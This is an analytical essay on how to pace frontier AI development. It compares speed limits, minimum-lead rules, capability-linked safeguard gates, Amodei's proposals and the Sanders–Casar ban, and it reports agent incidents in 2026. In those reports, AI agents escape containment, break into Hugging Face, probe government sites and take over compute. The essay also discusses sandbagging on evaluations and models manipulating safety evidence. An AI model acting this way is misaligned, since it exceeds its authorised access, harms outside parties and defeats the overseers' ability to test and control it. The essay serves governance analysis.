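- **Minimum lead:** *L* must not fall below a fixed amount *m*.
- **Minimum lead in months:** *L* ÷ *v* must not fall below a fixed time *τ*.

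The ratio rule is the relative-speed threshold written as a fraction. The minimum lead requires a safety margin of a certain size, however fast research is moving. The minimum in months requires the margin to be large enough to last a certain number of months if safety work stalled today. It uses the same inequality that gave a speed limit of *L* ÷ *τ*, but the permitted speed rises and falls with the lead.

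The following examples use a minimum lead of half a unit (half a normal year's progress) and a minimum time of six months. Both numbers are arbitrary.

| Situation | Lead | *v* | *r* | Ratio rule | Minimum lead | Minimum in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards already behind | −1 | 2 | 2 | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| Large but shrinking lead | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire (10 years left) |
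| Both sides very fast | 1 | 4 | 4 | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires (3 months left) |
| Thin lead, slow research | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire (12 months left) |

In the third row, the company has a comfortable lead, but its research is so fast that a stall in safety work would erase that lead in three months. In the last row, the company has plenty of time to respond, but its lead is so small that a slight error in measuring readiness could hide a deficit. A sensible policy would apply both minimums, requiring the lead to be at least *m* and at least *τ* × *v*.

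The minimum in months is slightly too generous when research is accelerating, because it assumes that today's speed will continue. With a lead of one unit and a speed of two units a year, the calculation gives six months. But if the speed is doubling every year, capability would use up the lead in a little over five months.

All of these rules require capability and readiness to be on the same scale. Whether anyone can measure readiness is a separate question, and even whether anyone can measure capability is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI progress. That objection also applies to fixed speed limits.

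### Why matching speeds is not enough

The first row of the table shows the main flaw in the ratio rule. The ratio is 1, which doesn't trigger the rule, although safeguards are one unit behind capability. If capability starts at 1 and readiness at 0, they reach 3 and 2 after one year and 7 and 6 after three, so the safeguards for each new level of capability arrive six months late.

A constant safety deficit may also become more dangerous as the systems improve, which was Amodei's worry about a more capable swarm with the same faults. Similarly, Bostrom's remark about equal gains for attack and defence is reassuring only if the defences were adequate to begin with.

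The ratio rule isn't triggered when safety work is behind but slowly catching up. If readiness advances at 2.5 units a year and capability at 2, the developer needs two years to close a deficit of one unit, and during that time it can keep building stronger systems without adequate safeguards. The ratio is also unstable over short periods because safety research advances unevenly. A month without measurable progress makes the denominator zero. Averaging over a year would solve that problem, but the rule would then respond more slowly to real changes.

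A minimum lead avoids these problems because it looks at the gap itself. With a minimum of half a unit, a developer that is one unit behind is in breach from the first day and has 1.5 units to make up. How long that takes depends on how far it slows down:

- If capability work stops and readiness still advances at two units a year, the developer needs nine months.
- If capability slows to one unit a year, it needs eighteen months.
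- If capability slows to 1.5 units a year, it needs three years.

The mildest of these slowdowns takes four times as long as stopping. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models, and by this calculation a developer can avoid a halt if it accepts a longer period of restraint or starts with a smaller deficit. The calculation assumes that safety work keeps its speed when capability work slows, which may not hold if both rely on the same automated researchers.

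A policy also has to say what the developer may do during those months. Otherwise, a company could admit the breach, slow down by a token amount and let the deficit last for years. A simple rule would bar further capability gains until the minimum lead is restored. Another would allow some gains but set a deadline for restoring the lead.

### When a developer claims safety progress

A serious objection to the ratio rule is that a company could excuse faster research by claiming safety progress. Suppose readiness advances by one unit a year, but the company reports two and lets capability advance by two. The reported ratio is 1, while readiness's true lead over capability shrinks by one unit a year. Incidents may not disprove the company's claim, because it can say that its safeguards were poor last year and are improving quickly.

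A claim about the lead is easier to test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that the safeguards around them were inadequate for systems of that capability. Under a minimum-lead rule, the company would have been in breach whatever progress it had recently made or claimed. But outsiders get this kind of evidence only after something has gone wrong, and a company without incidents may have been lucky.

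A better answer is to count only the readiness that someone outside the company has confirmed. Suppose evaluators confirm that safety readiness leads capability by one unit, the minimum lead is half a unit, and capability advances at two units a year. The company can continue for three months, then must hold capability steady until the evaluators confirm that readiness has risen. Exaggerating its progress would not let the company continue for longer, so it has a strong reason to let the evaluators in early.

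Slow evaluations would increase the required lead. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. At double speed, capability would advance by 22 weeks of normal progress in that time, which is most of a half-unit margin. The lead therefore has to cover the time needed for both evaluation and repair, or evaluators have to work inside the company continuously.

Amodei has proposed such evaluators. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would report incidents, help assess the alignment of models and training processes, and check that the company follows its stated practices. One reason he gave is that, although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More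 Years to Understand His Models*).

For a relative rule, though, the evaluators would need to do more than check compliance, because a company can follow all its stated practices and still have inadequate safeguards for its next model. The evaluators would need to choose their own tests, run them on the newest internal models and set the passing standard before seeing the results. They would also need the right to publish a bad result without the company's permission.

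Evaluators would have to check the capability side too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the delay to a training run that Anthropic announced in November, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The company also decides which projects count as safety work and which as capability work. Evaluators could address the scheduling problem by recording planned dates in advance. Classifying projects would be harder, because plenty of research serves both purposes.

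Someone outside the company would then have to act on the findings. In June, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, including risks from automated research. He compared this to the rules for aircraft and wrote mainly about the release of models. But a model can speed up AI research without leaving the company that built it, so a power to block releases would come too late. The rule would also have to cover the use of new models inside the company.

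Even if evaluators cannot quantify the lead, they could judge whether the safeguards are adequate for a particular level of capability, and forbid the company to go beyond that level until they have confirmed the safeguards for the next.

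## The case for tying each capability level to required safeguards

A rule of that kind is a safeguard gate. Applying it doesn't require measuring the speed of research, choosing a baseline rate or working out why progress sped up.

### How a gate works

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, is a fairly complete example. Anthropic described capabilities that would make its current protections inadequate, such as significant help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and then tested its models for those capabilities. It had to run a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or whenever the model had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. If the tests couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed.

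Once a model crossed this line, Anthropic needed filters that could withstand persistent attempts to get around them and enough security to keep out non-state thieves. Without those, it had to restrict the model's release and further scaling. But if Anthropic couldn't install the safeguards immediately, it promised to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, which left room for substitute measures.

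Tying safeguards to capability levels works only if tests accurately measure what a model can do. A model may do worse in a test than in real use, perhaps deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to use testing methods that overcome this or to assume the model has the highest ability consistent with its results.

METR set out the general idea in September 2023 and called it "responsible scaling". A developer would state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first version of its policy the same month. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper published that month by the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the idea to the whole industry. A developer that found dangerous capabilities in a model would pause some of its research and notify the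 others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

These rules are also called if-then commitments, after Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay its work if necessary to meet that requirement. Karnofsky presented these commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

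### Why a gate is a relative rule

A gate does not specify a speed, and it slows a company only when safeguards arrive later than capabilities. Suppose three capability levels are each a year apart at the normal pace of progress, and their safeguards will be ready in months 10, 22 and 40. The company may not go past a level until it has the safeguards for that level.

| Level | Safeguards ready | Normal speed: reaches level | Goes past it | Double speed: reaches level | Goes past it |
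|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| 2 | Month 22 | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 16 | Month 22 |
| 3 | Month 40 | Month 36 | Month 40 | Month 28 | Month 40 |

The company working at normal speed waits four months in total, and the company working at double speed waits 22. Both pass the third level in month 40 because they have to wait for the safeguards. If the second company's safety work also ran at double speed, the safeguards would be ready in months 5, 11 and 20, and it would wait only two months.

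Over a long period, a gate prevents capabilities from advancing faster on average than safeguards, as a relative rule is meant to do. But evaluators only have to decide whether the safeguards required for the next level are in place.

Having to wait also gives the company a commercial reason to fund safety work. A manager who wants to get past the table's third level sooner should move people from capability research to safeguards. Anthropic regards this kind of "forcing function" as one of the past successes of its policy. A plain speed limit doesn't create this incentive, because better safeguards don't raise the limit. But the manager also has a reason to declare the safeguards ready before they are, so a gate is much safer if someone else decides when they are ready.

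### What the companies require at the research threshold

Safeguard requirements are harder to write for automated AI research than for weapons capabilities. Safeguards for weapons capabilities mostly have to stop outsiders from misusing or stealing a model, but a company automating AI research also has to protect itself against its own staff and the models doing the research.

| Threshold | What the company needs | If it is missing |
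|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2: AI can do an entry-level researcher's work | Security against thieves other than states; a case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | Restrict release and further scaling |
| Anthropic 2.2: dramatic acceleration | Security at least against theft by states; probably a similar case | Restrict release and further scaling |
| Anthropic 3.4: company plan | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports | No unconditional halt |
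| Anthropic 3.4: recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe | Anthropic won't commit to following it alone |
| OpenAI: High | Security controls at the High standard | No release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Safeguards and security at the Critical standard, even during development | Halt development until the company has specified them |

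The first two rows set binding conditions for proceeding. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the company no longer promises to stop while its competitors carry on. It has promised to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Those recommendations are demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level four of the five defined by RAND, a research institute. Malicious insiders must not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe either, which probably requires controls that bind even the chief executive. The developer also has to argue that its models are unlikely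 to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then, AI systems may have done much of the research behind that argument and may be capable of manipulating it, so the developer should examine how much of its evidence could be false.

Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It includes an "eyes on everything" system, in which AI searches the company's development logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to get better at defeating its filters than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. These measures are useful, but a company could complete them all and still be unable to make the strong argument that Anthropic recommends to the industry.

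OpenAI's halt sets a stricter default, but it applies only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and a company can specify a safeguard long before it works. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model during its development. Together, these passages mean OpenAI must set the standard before resuming work and meet it as the work continues. The halt would be clearer if it lasted until the safeguards had passed their tests.

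### How long a testing buffer lasts

If a company discovers a dangerous capability only once a model has it, the required safeguards may come too late. A company can avoid this by designing its tests to trigger early. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the dangerous capability to appear.

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* in a normal year, and progress runs at *k* times its normal speed, a buffer of size *B* lasts

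12 × ln *B* ÷ (*k* × ln *g*) months

With the ninefold yearly growth from Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months at normal speed and 4.9 at double speed.

Some of that time may pass before the company notices that a model has crossed the trigger. If it tests after every fourfold gain, a model could be just below the trigger at one test and at almost four times the trigger level by the next. The model would then be only a 1.5-fold gain (6 ÷ 4) away from the danger. That gain takes 2.2 months at normal speed and 1.1 months at double speed, and testing may take up several weeks of that time.

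Checks tied to the calendar become less frequent relative to progress as AI research speeds up. Anthropic now issues risk reports every three to six months, and if AI research doubled in speed, each interval would cover twice as much progress.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use up a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time between tests at every fourfold gain | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
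| Growth between checks three months apart | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth between checks six months apart | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A ninefold gain is larger than the buffer, so a company that checked every six months could have a model below the trigger at one check and past the danger point at the next. Tests tied to effective compute avoid this, since they come twice as often when the pace of progress doubles.

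But people still need calendar time to build the safeguards. To have 9.8 months' notice when research moves twice as fast, a company needs a 36-fold buffer (6 × 6), so a buffer that is generous today becomes too small as research accelerates. The calculation also relies on effective compute alone, which is an incomplete measure of ability. Anthropic counted fine-tuning in months because it could not precisely estimate how much those improvements added.

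The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin should allow for later gains in capability, tests that miss what a model can do, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer can choose one that suits its own schedule and has no explicit duty to double it when research doubles in speed.

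### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's slowdowns in August and September 2026 give some idea of what a company does when it finds its protections inadequate. In August, besides pausing some of its training, it stopped any internal work on its next model that didn't meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the hold on its largest planned run lasted until 28 August. The restrictions were close to a gate, because a suspected capability helped prompt them and OpenAI let work continue where the controls were strong enough.

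OpenAI's pause after the agent's escape on 20 September was broader. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

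In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI describes this as a pause "to undertake safety and security work". It gives no end date for the pause and doesn't say who judged the new safeguards sufficient.

The September pause showed that a leading company was willing to stop its most valuable work, which sceptics of gates might not have expected. But an agent's escape triggered the pause, and a working gate would have stopped the work before there was an agent that could escape. OpenAI also chose its condition for resuming, confidence in its own safeguards, after its protections had failed. That is a far weaker condition than meeting a standard it had published in advance.

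OpenAI now proposes that developers across the industry be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models, because this has become harder as the models have improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure of capability, is also hard to compare between companies. It misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous through them without reaching the next threshold.

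### Amodei's fifth principle

A few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Under the fifth, "pacing the frontier", a qualified government agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements for each. It could block companies from training or deploying models that lacked the protections required for their capabilities. The fullest summary is in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece very hostile to the plan, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the same power. Amodei suggests the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the agency.

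His second principle would already let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The fifth goes further, because the agency would only have to show that a model had passed the threshold and lacked the safeguards, not that it was about to cause harm. That is much easier to prove, and the company would have to do the work of proving safety.

The condition is somewhat ambiguous. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it as a corresponding improvement in safeguards, while Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes it as a standard appropriate to the model's capability. A law should use the second description because the first has the same flaw as the ratio rule.

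Hot Air notes that Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. Like a plain speed limit, a cap would not depend on a company's safeguards, and it would also not capture progress from better algorithms.

The new proposal also covers more of a model's life cycle than the power to block deployment that Amodei asked for in June. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models involved. Blocking deployment would not have stopped any of these attacks. Under the fifth principle, the agency could intervene before training or internal use.

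The fourth principle would make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Unlike a gate, the wait applies however good the safeguards are, so it works like a speed limit and has the most effect when research is fast. If a generation of models takes 20 weeks, a 60-day wait makes the cycle about 40 percent longer. If it takes four weeks, as at OpenAI's fivefold speed, the cycle becomes about three times as long. This assumes that work on the next generation can't begin without the newest model, though in practice a company could make some progress with its older ones. The two rules would work well together because a wait gives people time to study the model and a gate makes sure that they act on what they find.

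Anthropic has voluntarily applied a version of the gate to its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. If Anthropic decides in January that the improvements are insufficient, it will wait longer, according to Mynavi News. But Anthropic will make that judgement itself, and six weeks is a short delay for a company that might otherwise have been moving at twice its old speed.

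It is less certain whether Anthropic will support a binding version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, wrote on X that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes that bill as an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except where they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The fifth principle would give the government the power that this draft would have restricted. Amodei says he will make such legislation one of his top priorities, so his sincerity will be fairly easy to test once Congress has a bill to consider.

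### When nobody has defined the safeguards

Tying a capability level to required safeguards takes a list of those safeguards, and for automated research the lists are vague. In 2025 Anthropic expected its higher research threshold to require protection against theft by states, and possibly something stronger, not yet described. It now admits that it can't specify in great detail in advance which safeguards will be needed, or even which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead of a list. This is honest, and probably wise given how fast the field is changing, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet.

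How much this matters depends on whether a company may proceed by default. OpenAI's rule halts development until the Critical standard is written. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to describe the necessary safeguards before it trained or deployed any model that reached the threshold. Under both rules, a company can't proceed until it knows what safeguards it needs. If a company only has to produce an argument, it may be able to proceed without knowing, because nobody has a standard for rejecting a weak argument. thezvi asks who would decide whether companies' risk assessments are good enough, and doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

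A closed default doesn't entirely solve this. The company still has to write the standard, and if it does so while a finished model sits unused, it will be tempted to require only the safeguards it already has. It would do better to write the standard one level earlier, when a strict requirement is easier to accept. OpenAI could do this at its High level.

Common Dreams reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future. Approving models one at a time could then become "safety-washing", where companies continue as dangerously as before but with official approval. Supporters of gates can reply that an agency should refuse approval when it can't tell how dangerous a model is. That is the right answer for a single doubtful model,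 but if the agency can never tell, the policy becomes a ban without anyone having argued for one. The case for gates therefore assumes that testing will be good enough to justify approval at least some of the time.

### How little warning a gate gives

A company can also reach a gate without warning. In the earlier example where the speed of capability doubled every year, the gate closed about two weeks after research reached double speed. The company would have had no signal from the gate itself to work faster on its safeguards. It would have had to stop when its staff and chips were most productive, which is when the pressure to reinterpret the requirements would be greatest.

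Earlier milestones help a company prepare safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a checkpoint well before its research thresholds, at the point where a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The company aimed to have its next level of security in place, or nearly so, by then. The current policy has only one threshold for AI research, although Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier ones with less demanding requirements. Because that threshold is a doubling of speed, the company could reach it before building most of its safeguards.

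Measuring research speed is useful even if the final decision should depend on whether the required safeguards are in place, because speed affects how early a company has to start building them. Suppose protection against theft by states takes 18 months to build. At normal speed, the company has to start when the capability level that requires it is 18 months of normal progress away. At double speed, it has to start when that level is three years of normal progress away, which is probably before anyone can test for the capability or describe the model that will have it.

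## The case for a ban, and the case that research speed is the wrong worry

Speed limits, relative rules and safeguard gates all let developers keep building more capable systems under certain conditions. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think no condition developers can meet would make it safe enough. Supporters of the "normal technology" view also object, but because they think AI does most of its harm when people use it, so the pace of research inside a company is a poor guide to danger.

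### Why a ban and not a slower pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system until it behaves well, without writing its goals themselves or knowing what goals the training has produced. Good behaviour could mean that the system shares its developers' aims, or only that good behaviour was rewarded in training, and nobody may be able to tell which until the system is too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to end up with strange goals that are incompatible with human survival. Engineers usually learn from their first disasters, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

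If safety readiness can't reach the level superintelligence requires, as Soares's doubts about the open letter implied, a minimum-lead rule applied honestly would amount to a ban. The reason to write the ban into law anyway is that people might misjudge how far safety readiness can go. Under a gate, someone has to approve each new generation of models, and any approval could be a fatal mistake. If each approval has a 2 percent chance of being one, twenty approvals carry about a one in three chance of at least one fatal mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

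That calculation assumes nobody gets a warning before the fatal mistake, which may be too pessimistic. The July attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, and it did little damage. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a more capable system would have good reason to hide its intentions until it could win.

Their claim covers systems built with anything like today's techniques and understanding, so a much deeper understanding of how AI works could in principle change their minds. They don't expect a good safety record with weaker models to carry over to stronger ones, so most of the evidence a company could offer in the next few years wouldn't persuade them.

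The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was more explicit. It called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in", as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). This is close to a safeguard gate that starts closed and that no company can open by itself. But it doesn't specify how much agreement counts as a broad consensus. Some researchers consider human extinction the likely result and others consider it a fantasy, so the gate might never open, which many of the signatories would presumably accept.

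Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He also argues that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly factual, over whether anyone can make such systems safe. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing Amodei proposes would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

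### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill on 3 September 2026 and introducing it on 23 September. Their definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the day of the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

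Models already on sale in 2026 arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so the first definition could have permanently banned existing products. The second allows them, at least until they surpass people at most things. But it doesn't specify whether "people" means an average person or the best expert in each field, and a model could surpass the average person years before it surpasses the experts.

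The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

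Casar said one provision of the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On a press call he described its target as recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By that description, a company that handed its research over to AI would violate the provision even if its progress didn't speed up, while a company whose researchers used AI tools to work twice as fast might not.

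Unlike the 2025 statement's prohibition, the bill's is permanent, so only another act of Congress could lift it. The Los Angeles Times thought the bill unlikely to pass even in September, when several employees of leading AI companies supported it. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Rep. Brad Sherman consulted Soares on a bill of his own, but even he thinks a pause is unlikely, according to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

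### A ban also needs a measurable line

To send someone to prison, a prosecutor would have to prove that they broke the ban, but superintelligence has no clear-cut definition, as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* points out. Waiting for proof would also defeat the ban's purpose. The new department would have to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which would be difficult if the sponsors are right about what such a system could do.

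A workable ban therefore has to apply earlier, to something officials can measure. The usual choice is the amount of computation used in training. According to Congress Docket, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines superintelligence separately by what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much lower limit, under which nobody should have more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

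Better algorithms weaken any fixed line of this kind. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so after two years a developer could do with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶. Doubling the overall pace in that illustration requires automation to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. At that speed, about 1.4 × 10²³ operations would be enough after two years, and a line set at 10²⁶ to stop a certain level of capability would be more than 700 times too high.

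Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit, but they would need an estimate of research speed to know how far. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. That would make the limit last longer, but it would require governments to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips. Supporters of a ban can reply that the limit doesn't have to be exact and that they would rather set it too low than too high. This is reasonable if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but otherwise setting the limit too low would be very expensive.

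### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to its effects.

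They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations begin to use those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage takes its own time. If a new method takes one year to invent and ten to spread through the economy, doubling the speed of invention shortens the whole process from 11 years to 10.5, or by less than 5 percent.

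Much of their evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 kinds of systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Caution about newer methods is often justified. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

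The number of users can make AI adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity took almost 40 years to bring large gains to factories, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades.

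On this view, doubling a company's research speed doesn't necessarily double the risk to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should instead limit what AI systems can do where they are used, for example by giving each system only the access it needs and making it stop automatically when something goes wrong. They add that drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

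This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth, but a weaker one about accidents and attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the two authors pointed out that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

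AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy either, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Harm can also begin inside the company, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, but that OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

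### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted much of this criticism. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

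They kept the rest of their view. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so the immediate failure was OpenAI's. By control they mean limiting and monitoring what a system can do, whatever its goals, and they would put additional money into that before alignment. They also saw some support for their belief that dangers appear gradually, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm.

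They want standards for how AI companies organise and govern themselves, which they consider a key way to pace frontier development. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capabilities, given enough investment. This position is much closer to a relative rule than their 2025 one. If control has to keep up with capabilities, then how fast capabilities advance matters, even if what happens after deployment matters more.

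### Who gains from a speed limit

Another objection is that strict rules give governments too much power and protect the companies that already lead. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that strict controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise, and would give more power to the firms with the best political connections.

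Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument about governments in more detail. They argue that a rival state can match the most advanced AI within months, so restrictions on who may have dangerous capabilities would gradually stop working and governments would keep adding new ones. These might begin with licences for new models and extend to what researchers may publish or even where they may work. They compare this with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have held back online banking and shopping if the government had not eventually abandoned them. They fear that controls aimed at one danger would permanently expand government power.

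They are most suspicious of rules that act before anyone has shown harm, that restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or that bypass normal lawmaking. A speed limit is precautionary. But a company is directly responsible if its own agents attack outsiders during its research, and Congress could pass a limit in the ordinary way. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to emergency orders against releasing models than to a law on research inside the largest companies.

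The worry about incumbents depends on how lawmakers write the limit. Suppose the law limits every developer to double the normal speed, and a challenger is one normal year's progress behind the leader. The challenger can catch up in a year by moving at double speed if the leader moves at normal speed, but it can never legally catch up if the leader also moves at double speed.

A limit that applied only near the frontier would let challengers close most of that gap. Anthropic's threshold is also less of a problem for them, because it requires automation to be a substantial cause of the acceleration, and a company that is behind can move quickly by copying known methods. But a small company would still find it harder than a large one to pay for safety staff and outside evaluations.

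Regulators can also favour incumbents by being too lenient. Westover and Sheffield, who warned of safety-washing under Amodei's plan, also called it regulatory capture. So critics who want more freedom for AI and critics who want much stricter rules both fear that the leading companies will shape the regulator.

### Human control as the threshold

Narayanan might accept a threshold based on "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people. He considers this a better target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or a level of harm. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's figures on automation, he pointed to software companies where AI writes almost all the code, yet the pace of new releases has risen only moderately. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify clearly. He welcomes this bottleneck because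 it helps them stay in control, and that control could break down in a closed loop.

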